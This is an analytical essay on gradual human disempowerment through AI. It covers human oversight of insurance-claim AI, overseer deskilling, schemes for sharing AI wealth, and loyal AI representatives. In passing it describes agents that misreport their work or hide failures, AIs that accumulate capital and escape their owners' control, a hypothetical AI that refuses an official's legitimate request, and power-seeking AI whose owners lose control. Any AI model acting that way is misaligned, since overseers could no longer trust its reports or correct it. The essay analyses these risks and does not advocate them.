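| A random 5 per cent, 3 minutes each | 25 | 3 | 1 every two days |
| A random 5 per cent, 15 minutes each | 125 | 16 | 1 every two days |

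A company that has just stopped paying 2,000 handlers can afford 62 reviewers, so people can check this many decisions. But the number of reviewers needed grows with the number of decisions, and AI could increase that number by making decisions cheaper. Customers with AI assistants, for example, might start filing claims and appeals that were once too much bother. If the volume doubled every year, full review would need about 2,000 people after five years, as many as the company employed before it automated.

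Sampling costs much less and is good at finding common faults. If the AI underpaid 2 per cent of claims, a random 5 per cent sample would contain about ten underpaid claims a day, and reviewers would soon see a pattern. But 19 out of 20 rare mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

Three minutes may not be enough either, because an agent settling a claim might read a long medical file, message a garage and consult several other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues say oversight has grown harder as AI systems have become more sophisticated. They describe how overseers have to keep track of an agent's plans, reasoning and tools, which can produce text faster than anyone can read it. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their work or hide failures. Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 rests on a naive assumption that a person can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and then halt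 or reverse it.

A supervisor can have the legal right to shut down an AI but little practical freedom to do so. If a supervisor at the insurer pressed the stop button, the 62 reviewers could settle about 310 claims the next day, at the old rate of five each. Nearly 9,700 others would go unsettled, and as many again the day after. The supervisor would probably press the button only if letting the AI run seemed worse than leaving thousands of people without their money. The company could keep more claims handlers in reserve, but the cost would grow with every job it automates.

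### Do overseers keep their skills?

The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to step in when something rare and difficult happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents keep asking users for permission, and after enough requests users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, so the strength of their argument depends on the studies they cite.

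In the best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 from before the clinics adopted it and 648 from afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients, or a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

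Randomised experiments avoid that problem, though they have so far tested simpler tasks over shorter periods. Chin and colleagues report three trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fractions test, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. They also gave up more often. Some of the difference may come from the surprise of losing help, and would perhaps fade with practice. But an overseer who has to take over from a failing system faces the same surprise and may have no time to practise.

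People can also rely too much on AI while it is still available. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025 for those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checks. Such incidents became more common as the use of AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade. Incident reports don't measure how often people rely on AI safely, but these do show that the problem began before today's chatbots. It also affects professionals, such as the lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

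Adding more approvers may not help if each assumes someone else has looked. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it for approval. The company fired its chief executive over the scandal, but the approval process had not prevented it.

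Even attentive overseers may not improve the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but slightly worse (by about 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teams tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These experiments used older AI, and today's models outperform people at many more tasks, so human checks probably make decisions worse in more cases now.

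Research since then suggests that the outcome depends on how people use AI. Chin and colleagues describe a 2025 study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues. Consultants who gave AI selected parts of a task and kept the judgement for themselves improved in their own field. Those who worked with AI throughout, testing and extending its answers, became better at using it. Consultants who handed over both the analysis and the evaluation worked fast, but their work lacked depth and they learned nothing new. Overseers at an efficient company are likely to be in this last group, because the company saves money by handing over the analysis.

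Losing a skill is often harmless. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that matches work better. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this for narrow skills such as mental arithmetic, where calculators are reliable. They worry more about critical thinking and judgement, which people use for almost everything, including deciding whether to trust an AI.

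For gradual disempowerment, though, it matters whether people could take a job back, even if the AI is good at it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the company had gone too far, and it started hiring again. This reversal is encouraging, but it was possible because plenty of people still knew how to deal with customers. After twenty years of automation, a company might not find anyone with the skills to do the work.

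### Slowing people down on purpose

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to put some effort back into oversight. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Mitchell says technology companies usually want their products to be "frictionless", and argues that some friction is useful because it draws attention to things people would otherwise miss.

Employers could require reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's answer doesn't influence theirs. Before approving something risky, reviewers might also have to say what evidence would change their mind. Employers could plant known mistakes in the AI's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They could also rotate staff, limit the length of sessions, and make everyone occasionally do the underlying job without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would remove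 targets that reward reviewers for speed, and would not give the job to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

Another proposal is to track how long reviewers take and how often they override the AI, which might help show whether people are losing influence. A reviewer who spends less time as the cases get harder has probably stopped paying attention. But the tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know their employer counts overrides may start overriding good decisions to look alert.

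Many of these measures are sensible and some are cheap. Planted mistakes and rotation work even when reviewers do not realise their attention has slipped. But the measures come largely from research on earlier kinds of automation, and nobody has yet shown that together they keep overseers of AI agents effective for years. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

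The more thorough measures add to the wage bill. If the insurer's 62 reviewers spent one day in five settling claims without AI, the company would need about 78 people to do the same amount of checking. If they first spent 15 minutes forming their own view of each claim, it would need more than 300.

Competition would eliminate human review faster for some decisions than for others. Three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. If the AI settles a claim for 10 cents, adding the check makes processing 16 times as expensive. That hardly matters on a $3,000 claim, and customers might gladly pay the extra $1.50 for the right to have a person look at it. For a decision worth a few cents, such as which news story to show someone next, no company would pay for a human check unless the law required it. So human review may last longest for large, visible decisions such as loans and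 surgery, while AI makes millions of small ones that shape what people read and buy.

Review also takes time. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents are useful because they can work by themselves, so heavy oversight can remove the reason for using one. An insurer that pays in seconds will attract customers from one that pays the next morning. This disadvantage recurs every year, so a company that keeps people in charge can fall further behind over time, as in the earlier example of two insurers growing at different rates.

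The argument for oversight changes if AI becomes better than its reviewers. An insurer benefits from employing reviewers while they still catch mistakes. Once their corrections do more harm than good, the insurer will see them as an expense that also lowers quality. The remaining reasons to keep them are accountability and human control over some decisions, which benefit the public more than the insurer. Only a law could then keep the reviewers in their jobs, and the companies employing them would want it repealed.

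Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that well-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. They say the objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an AI serving many users will sometimes fail some of them because they want conflicting things. They also worry that training AI on users' approval could make oversight worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour smooth summaries that discourage a closer look. This feedback loop is plausible, but so far they offer it only as a possibility.

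### Whose control does oversight protect?

Even if all of this succeeds, the insurer will have dismissed more than 1,900 of its 2,000 handlers, who will have lost the influence that came with their jobs. This is true even if its 62 reviewers are rested and well trained, check every claim and correct every error, every other company does the same, and no AI ever does anything its owner would object to. If the owners decide to pay out as little as the law permits, the reviewers' job is to make sure the AI carries out that decision.

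Oversight of this kind protects the owner's control over the AI, not most people's influence over the economy. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even if every company and ministry oversaw its AI perfectly. In some cases, good oversight could even speed up disempowerment. Employers hold back from automating partly because they don't trust AI, and good oversight gives them a reason to trust it.

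Stronger oversight could do harm if the main danger is that power ends up with a few people. When a government orders its officials to do something cruel, some of them may refuse. An AI system under the government's reliable control might not, in which case better oversight would remove a check on the people at the top. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but that the government can use AI to limit what voters can do, increasing its own control at their expense.

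Defenders of oversight can reply that it doesn't have to serve the owner. Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reviewer should notice when an AI treats someone unfairly. A regulator can also check whether the company's instructions are lawful. That would help people with rejected claims, which is a good reason to prefer outside oversight to a company's own, but it would still leave the former handlers without wages or bargaining power. Even so, it seems unfair to reject oversight because it cannot solve the whole problem. Without it, even the owners could lose control of the AI, and it would be harder for anyone else to hold the owners responsible.

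### Controlling outcomes without controlling each AI

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they want, and define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". The goals must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though it reliably happens. Most definitions of losing control instead describe an AI that people can no longer restrain, and Chin and colleagues think much of the debate focuses on the wrong question.

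In this account, control has four conditions. Suppose the citizens of a country want insurers to pay every valid claim within a month.

1. They must be able to set goals and change them later. Here they might elect a parliament that writes the one-month limit into law, and that can shorten it to two weeks if a month proves too slow.
2. They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over. A regulator could collect payment times, pick out the slow insurers and fine them.
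3. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from the study of control systems. Twenty inspectors may be too few if insurers change their AI every night.
4. The goals of the different parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal. If a fine is smaller than what an insurer saves by paying late, the insurer will keep paying late and treat the fine as a business expense.

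Nobody has to approve individual settlements for this to work, or even understand how the AI reaches them. Chin and colleagues compare it to a shepherd who controls a flock through a sheepdog without giving orders to each sheep. The worldwide ban on CFCs worked in a similar way. Scientists noticed that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer gradually began to recover, although nobody supervised every factory that used them. This kind of control doesn't require more inspectors for every extra decision.

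Oversight can also fail without any AI gaining control. Courts now face fake evidence that is easy to produce with AI but still hard to check. The same could happen to the insurance regulator. If its inspectors can examine 400 complaints a day, and AI tools raise the number they receive from the normal 300 to 5,000, each day's complaints will take more than twelve days to examine, and genuine ones will get lost among the rest. The regulator would lose control without anyone taking it, even though every AI involved may be doing exactly what its user asked.

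The first condition may be the hardest to protect, because AI can influence what people want. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. One experiment on one network cannot show how large such effects will be elsewhere, but it suggests that removing an AI may not undo its influence.

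The definition has a weakness, because Chin and colleagues let the people setting a goal decide what counts as plausible. People who have lost influence may learn to want less, and a former claims handler who hoped only for a small income and some entertainment would count as being in control. The four conditions are therefore better for finding where control is failing than for proving that people still have it.

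Control over outcomes also depends on the government's incentives. An insurance regulator, for example, needs a government that will pay for inspectors and set fines large enough to deter violations. A government that depends on taxes on insurers' AI profits would have less reason to do either.

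## Would sharing the wealth from AI keep people powerful?

If AI takes over most paid work, governments could still give people a share of what AI earns. This would help the claims handlers who have already lost their jobs, while a pause or better oversight would do little for them. In 2026 the idea had unusually broad support. Senator Sanders, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of some version of it, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, called for federal cheques amounting to a "universal high income". Some supporters are protecting themselves. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Dario Amodei warned billionaires that if they did not back a good tax on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

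Someone who lives on payments funded by AI wealth depends on whoever makes the payments, while someone who owns shares in an AI company has property that a government would have to take away, and possibly a vote on what the company does.

### Four ways to share it

The first scheme taxes AI companies or their owners and pays everybody a basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment. Governments would need new taxes for this, because they now rely mainly on taxing wages and consumption, and the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect AI to erode both (*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, 2026). They think consumption taxes could raise most of the revenue once wages shrink. Later, if autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources, people's spending may be too small a part of the economy to rely on for taxes, and governments may have to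 tax the AI systems themselves.

Korinek and Lockwood treat that last tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose AI systems hold assets worth $100 that grow by 10 per cent a year. If people take all $10 of growth each year, they get $10 a year for ever. If they take 4 per cent of the assets instead, they get only $4 in the first year, but the assets grow by 6 per cent a year. The payment then passes $10 after 16 years and reaches about $23 after thirty. The lower tax eventually gives people more, but only if they can still collect it in thirty years, when the AI systems will own nearly six times as much as they do now.

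The second scheme is a public wealth fund, which owns assets on behalf of the public and spends or pays out the returns. Norway's fund, built on oil revenue, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to the magazine Prospect. Alaska's much smaller fund pays each resident about $1,000 a year.

The third scheme gives capital to individuals. In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes extending the investment accounts that the American government has begun opening for newborns, first to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Some of the money could be in shares of AI companies. An account that starts with $10,000 and grows by 7 per cent a year holds about $14,000 after five years and $150,000 after forty, so it would help a newborn a lot but do very little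 for a claims handler who loses a job in 2031. Anthropic accepts this, and would pair the accounts with income support.

Finally, governments could guarantee everyone the use of some computing power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that each person might get a share of the computing power behind a future model, to use, sell or give away. A former claims handler could use that share to run AI that does paid work, or rent it to a company.

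| Scheme | What each person gets | Who controls the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Money | Their present owners |
| Wealth fund without votes | A share of the returns | Their present owners |
| Wealth fund with votes | A share of the returns, and a say through elected officials | Their present owners together with the government |
| Capital accounts | Property | Shareholders, including account holders if their shares carry votes |
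| Guaranteed computing power | The use of machines | Their present owners |

### The 2026 proposals

Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would owe a one-time tax of half its shares, which would go to a fund in the U.S. Treasury. According to the bill's official summary, companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

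Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A payout of 5 per cent a year would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so this would replace only about 3 per cent of wages. Replacing all wages at the same payout rate would take a fund of about $240 trillion.

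Even the $1,000 is uncertain. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If they paid dividends worth 1 per cent of their value, each person would get about $200. There is a good reason for the ban, though, because a fund that sold shares to pay people would give up the votes that come with those shares.

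Those votes are the main difference between this bill and the other proposals. The president would choose seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. At most four could belong to one party, and some would represent labour, AI safety and privacy. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, notes that the commission would also pick directors for each company's board. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that would eliminate large numbers of jobs.

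OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, in a paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains from AI may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The company also suggested taxing automated labour and relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to Techstrong's *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*. The paper didn't specify a tax rate or the size of the fund. The fund would give citizens a financial stake, but Sanders also wants to give them "the ability to stand up and say no".

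Altman has since offered 5 per cent of OpenAI to a national fund and proposed that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. Prospect suspects that this would be a cheap way to buy protection from regulation, because a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed. Similarly, Norway still licenses new oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental ambitions. The Sanders bill has a milder form of the same problem. Its commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and delaying a risky but profitable AI system might reduce everybody's next payment.

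Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would first try to keep people in work, for example with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance that tops up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, governments could add a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax. Amodei thinks that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matters more than their income, but that policy can't address it directly. He deals with the state's power over its citizens separately, and suggests, among other things, that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

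Anthropic's framework recommends capital accounts now, while unemployment is about 5 per cent, because they take so long to grow. It lists wealth funds only as one idea worth studying if unemployment passes its historical peaks.

### Would a government listen to people it pays?

Suppose a claims handler pays $15,000 a year in tax. If the government treats handlers so badly that they strike or emigrate, it loses money. Now suppose the handler has lost the job and the government pays them a basic income of $20,000 a year. If they emigrate, the government saves that money.

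The central objection to sharing wealth through the state is that governments could treat people worse once they no longer need them. This is also the main worry behind The Intelligence Curse. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment, said "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin.

Duvenaud also expects a basic income to set citizens against one another. Today one person can usually get richer without making a neighbour poorer. If everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, more for one group means less for the rest, so each group has a reason to want the others to be less educated, less organised and less free to speak. The government would have to judge whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud admits the argument isn't conclusive, because citizens could also campaign together for a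 larger pot.

Pensioners are a fair counterexample. Many of them live largely on public money and no employer needs them, yet politicians in most democracies take great care not to offend them. Their case shows that explicit influence can protect people who have little implicit influence left. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and it is much less clear whether explicit influence could protect people in a country where nobody had implicit influence.

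Oil states offer a partial test because their governments can get income from something other than their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences between countries. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments reduce demands for democracy by keeping taxes low and handing out favours, and also lets them pay for stronger security forces.

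Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil producers differ from other countries in many ways, and a country that was already a dictatorship when it found oil is weak evidence of oil's effect. So Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a move to democracy less likely only after governments took over that income.

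If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes less from a country's wealth than from the government collecting it directly. That would be a reason to give people the assets that earn AI profits rather than pay them from a treasury funded by those profits. But the dispute isn't settled, and oil states have always needed some people, including the soldiers and police who keep their rulers in office, whereas a government with AI-run security forces might need far fewer.

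Supporters of wealth funds usually point to Norway and Alaska. Both had elected governments before they set up their funds, and most of their people still work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* points to Russia, which is draining its fund for the war in Ukraine, and to Iran, which uses its fund to finance Hezbollah and Hamas. Even in Alaska, payments vary from year to year as the state government takes money from the fund for its own budget. A wealth fund seems to serve people well where they can already hold their government to account, but there is little sign that it helps them gain that power.

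The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is more optimistic. He thinks that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work. He also argues that power can come from being able to do damage as well as from being needed, and that societies could find ways to spread such power deliberately, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it is hard to imagine an arrangement that gives millions of people enough destructive power to worry a government but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

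### Who would own the capital?

Today, inequality from accumulating capital partly corrects itself. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as owners buy more, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Trammell expects this correction to fail once robots can swing the hammers. Extra machines would then stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

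Most people would enter such an economy with very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42 per cent held no stocks. The poorer half have roughly half their wealth in housing, and an old house in Kansas City, for example, does not help make computers or robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Trammell expects that without strong redistribution, almost everything will end up with those who were richest at the start and saved the most, or with their heirs.

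Taxing capital could prevent this, but capital can move abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can reinvest all the returns in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Trammell therefore thinks a lasting tax would need international agreement, which would be hard to maintain because a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow all the others.

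All this assumes that capital stays in human hands. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), doubts that it would, even if people owned every asset when the change began and nobody used force. Millidge's example is again the European aristocrats, who lost their dominance despite their land and political control.

Part of the aristocrats' trouble was that land stopped being the most valuable thing to own. Investors might try to avoid this by buying a little of everything, but Millidge points out that most of the growth in a changing economy comes from new companies, which outsiders find hard to buy into. AIs could also accumulate money of their own. To prevent that, people would have to charge each independent AI the most it could afford for the use of their capital. Landlords could come close to this with tenant farmers because everybody knew roughly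 what a field would yield, but an AI running a new kind of business would know much better than its investors what the business was worth.

If AIs keep 1 per cent of the gains in each round of investment and reinvest them, people's share falls to about 90 per cent after ten rounds and to half after 69. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the gains in today's economy. If they captured exactly half, their share would fall to 3 per cent after five rounds. Owners might lose control even sooner, since shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones.

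Different growth rates can have the same effect without any leak. Suppose households and AI-run firms each start with $100 of capital, and no person owns the firms' capital. Households spend part of their returns, so their capital grows by 5 per cent a year. The firms reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent. The table shows how much capital each group has after thirty years, with and without a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the firms' capital.

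| Policy | Households' capital | Firms' capital | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $432 | $1,745 | 20% |
| Households receive the tax and spend it | $432 | $876 | 33% |
| Households receive the tax and invest it | $876 | $876 | 50% |

In the first row, households end up with more than four times as much as they began with, but their share falls from half to a fifth. They are much richer but relatively disempowered. The other two rows use the same tax rate. If people spend the proceeds, as many would spend a basic income, they live better for thirty years, but their share still falls, though more slowly. If they keep the proceeds as capital, their share holds. So even a large one-off gift of stock may not be enough if people have to live on what it earns while other owners reinvest.

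Defenders of property rights question the assumption that nobody owns the firms. If people hold the shares, the $1,745 in the first row belongs to people too, though probably not many. One reader replied to Millidge that AIs that reliably served their owners would give human investors managers as able as any independent AI and fully devoted to enriching them, which the aristocrats never had. Others argue that AI companies would want property law kept in force to protect themselves from one another, and that people would benefit from the same courts.

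These are strong replies if AIs do what their owners want, but they don't remove every danger. People could lose their property legally, through clever advertising, contracts they don't understand and laws that lobbyists have rewritten. Duvenaud also worries that once land or energy runs short, an acre that supports one family might instead run millions of digital minds, and setting it aside for the family could look selfish. Duvenaud still thinks people might keep a small income from their property indefinitely.

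Millidge concedes that nearly everyone might live far better than today while their share shrinks towards zero, and that their political power would probably outlast their economic power. Firms have little commercial reason to build AIs that pursue their own long-term aims when they could build ones that follow instructions. Millidge would therefore use regulation to keep AIs with such aims out of the economy. Capital ownership has a much better chance of protecting people if the law also stops AIs from owning property.

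### Which schemes protect influence?

A basic income could prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as the government kept paying it. But it would give people no more say over AI than before, and a government that stopped needing them could cut it in an annual budget. OpenAI's kind of fund is somewhat more secure, because a large pool of public assets is harder to remove quietly than a budget line. It still gives people only money, and Alaska's experience suggests that politicians will take money out of it.

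The Sanders fund would also protect some of people's influence. Through the commission, voters could affect which AI systems companies release and how many workers they replace, and they would keep this influence when labour lost its value. But their influence would be indirect, because it would depend on seven people whom the president nominates. If elections stopped working, whoever controlled the government would also hold half the votes in every large AI company, so this is the most dangerous of the schemes to get wrong. It is also the clearest case of burden shifting, since the fund protects people in the economy only if something else protects them from the state.

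Capital accounts would give millions of owners a reason to defend property law, and people with their own income can pay for lawyers, newspapers and campaigns that the government dislikes. Trammell argues that this independence is the main reason to keep private property at all once work is automated. If independence didn't matter, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. But an account holder with a few shares in each of five hundred companies has no real influence over any of them unless many holders vote together. Some holders would also sell everything and be left with nothing, so Trammell suggests that a limit on how fast people can spend their capital might become necessary.

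Guaranteed computing power gives people something to produce with, and it could protect some implicit influence if companies had to rent or buy it from them. The guarantee would have to be a share of the total, because a fixed amount would matter less as the total grew. It would also need protection from data centre operators, since an operator who can switch off a person's share has as much power over that person as a government that can stop a payment.

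The American proposals would do little for a claims handler in Manila who loses their job because of the same companies. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones mainly by putting underused labour to better use, and Trammell expects this to stop working once machines can do the work. Poor countries' governments could tax the AI that local businesses use, but their citizens would own little of the companies that make it and would have no vote on the commission that oversees those companies.

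## Would a loyal AI representative for every person be enough?

Someone who owns shares in an AI company still has to notice when its managers stop serving the shareholders, and know what to do about it. Rich people pay lawyers and fund managers to help with this. An AI representative, an AI that advises one person and acts in that person's interests, could do the same for everyone else.

Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* argues that AI representatives would solve most of the problem if they were truly loyal, they were about as capable as the AI that others use, and people got them before losing power. Greenblatt reasons that most people already have votes, savings and jobs, and mainly need help to use them well.

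### What a representative would do

Suppose a claims handler at the insurance company has an AI representative when the company starts to automate. The representative warns that the staff will have little bargaining power in five years, and suggests that they demand shares in the company now. It also invests the handler's savings as skilfully as the insurer's AI invests the company's reserves. Greenblatt calls this kind of investing "strategy stealing". A small investor with equally good AI can copy what large investors do, so someone who owns a thousandth of a country's capital can keep that share, as long as they save the same fraction of their returns as other investors.

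Representatives would also watch institutions. They could tell shareholders that a company was slipping out of their control, or voters that an election would soon stop mattering. They would point out when a user seemed to be making a mistake by the user's own standards, unless the user had asked them not to.

A representative that is secretly loyal to its manufacturer would be worse than none. Greenblatt therefore wants mandatory interoperability, a rule or norm that AI companies must let outsiders retrain their models in depth. Inspectors could check that the access was real, or the companies could hand their models to secure third parties that would provide the access. Many firms could then sell versions of the same model and compete to make theirs the most loyal to its user. Telecoms regulators have done something similar by making network owners carry rival services. The AI companies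 could earn about as much as before, but they would lose control over who uses their models and for what, except for safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

Greenblatt also thinks companies should release new models often, so that the AI they use internally is never far ahead of what the public has. Frequent releases would show people what AI can do while they still have the power to respond.

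One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that access for retraining would help much. The reader argued that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that retraining changes neither. Another reader replied that competition among the firms selling retrained models could cut into those profits, and that controlled access lets people use models that would be too dangerous to publish in full. Greenblatt wrote the proposals in about an hour and a half and presented them as quick guesses, so they leave many questions unanswered, including who would pay.

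### Would people act on a warning?

In an exchange with Kulveit, Greenblatt went further and argued that gradual disempowerment would mostly solve itself if AI reliably did what its users wanted. Before changing how a company is run, its board could ask an AI what the change would lead to. If the AI predicted that people would lose control of the company, the board would do something else. This wouldn't require altruism or cooperation with rivals, since the directors would only have to want to keep their own power. They could even let AI run the company from day to day, as long as they still asked where such changes would lead.

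Kulveit, who thinks leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, asked who would be consulting these AIs. An official's AI might reply that the country was heading toward disempowerment and that only drastic government reform could prevent it. It might then refuse to help because government systems were supervising it, and offer mental health advice instead. Kulveit also doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align today's AI with individual users. Another critic pointed to climate change, where scientists have described the danger in detail but governments still do too little to address it together.

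Competition could also put people who act on the advice at a disadvantage. A critic in the same discussion imagined two rival groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the group's people must stay in charge. The critic expects Group A to win, but its people to lose control of what they have won.

Greenblatt replied that B's AI can seek power in all the same ways and leave people only the final say over how to use it, which would put B at very little disadvantage. B might lose ground once, while making sure that its AI is trustworthy. In Greenblatt's example, two companies race for a prize that only one can win, and B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends one month on safety work, which has an even chance of succeeding. It still finishes first if it started more than a month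 ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its people therefore win and stay in charge in one case out of six. If the safety work took no time and always succeeded, they would do so in one case out of two.

That is a heavy loss, but Greenblatt would call it a failure to align AI, and he sees no reason for B's share of power to keep shrinking afterwards. The critic expects every new generation of AI to need the same care. If B had to spend a second month on the next generation, with the same odds, its chance would fall to one in 24. Again, it matters whether keeping people in charge requires a sacrifice once or repeatedly, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

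Greenblatt concedes that a typical person should not find the argument reassuring. The insurer's directors could follow excellent advice, keep their own power and still dismiss all the claims handlers.

### An AI that works as part of its user

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a corrigible AI would remove the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, but Wentworth uses the word in a stronger sense, for an AI that behaves like a part of its user and has no purposes of its own. It would be more like prosthetic legs than a team of bearers carrying someone in a chair. A person who gave work to such an AI would become more capable without handing over any power. Wentworth admits that nobody yet has a technical plan for building one.

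One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective action problems. The co-author thought it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate a way out. But they might also rush to commit to threats before the others did, or the weaker states might refuse every compromise for fear of a trap.

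The co-author also offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have devoted human advocates. Other people in the city work for companies and governments that want the land. The advocates can't earn as much as people who have no monkeys to look after. As bids and taxes rise, even monkeys with index funds have to sell their trees, and then they go broke paying rent. The analogy assumes that many people in the city don't work for monkeys. Wentworth's claim therefore avoids the objection only if nearly all AI is an extension of some person, but companies have strong reasons to build AI that serves the company.

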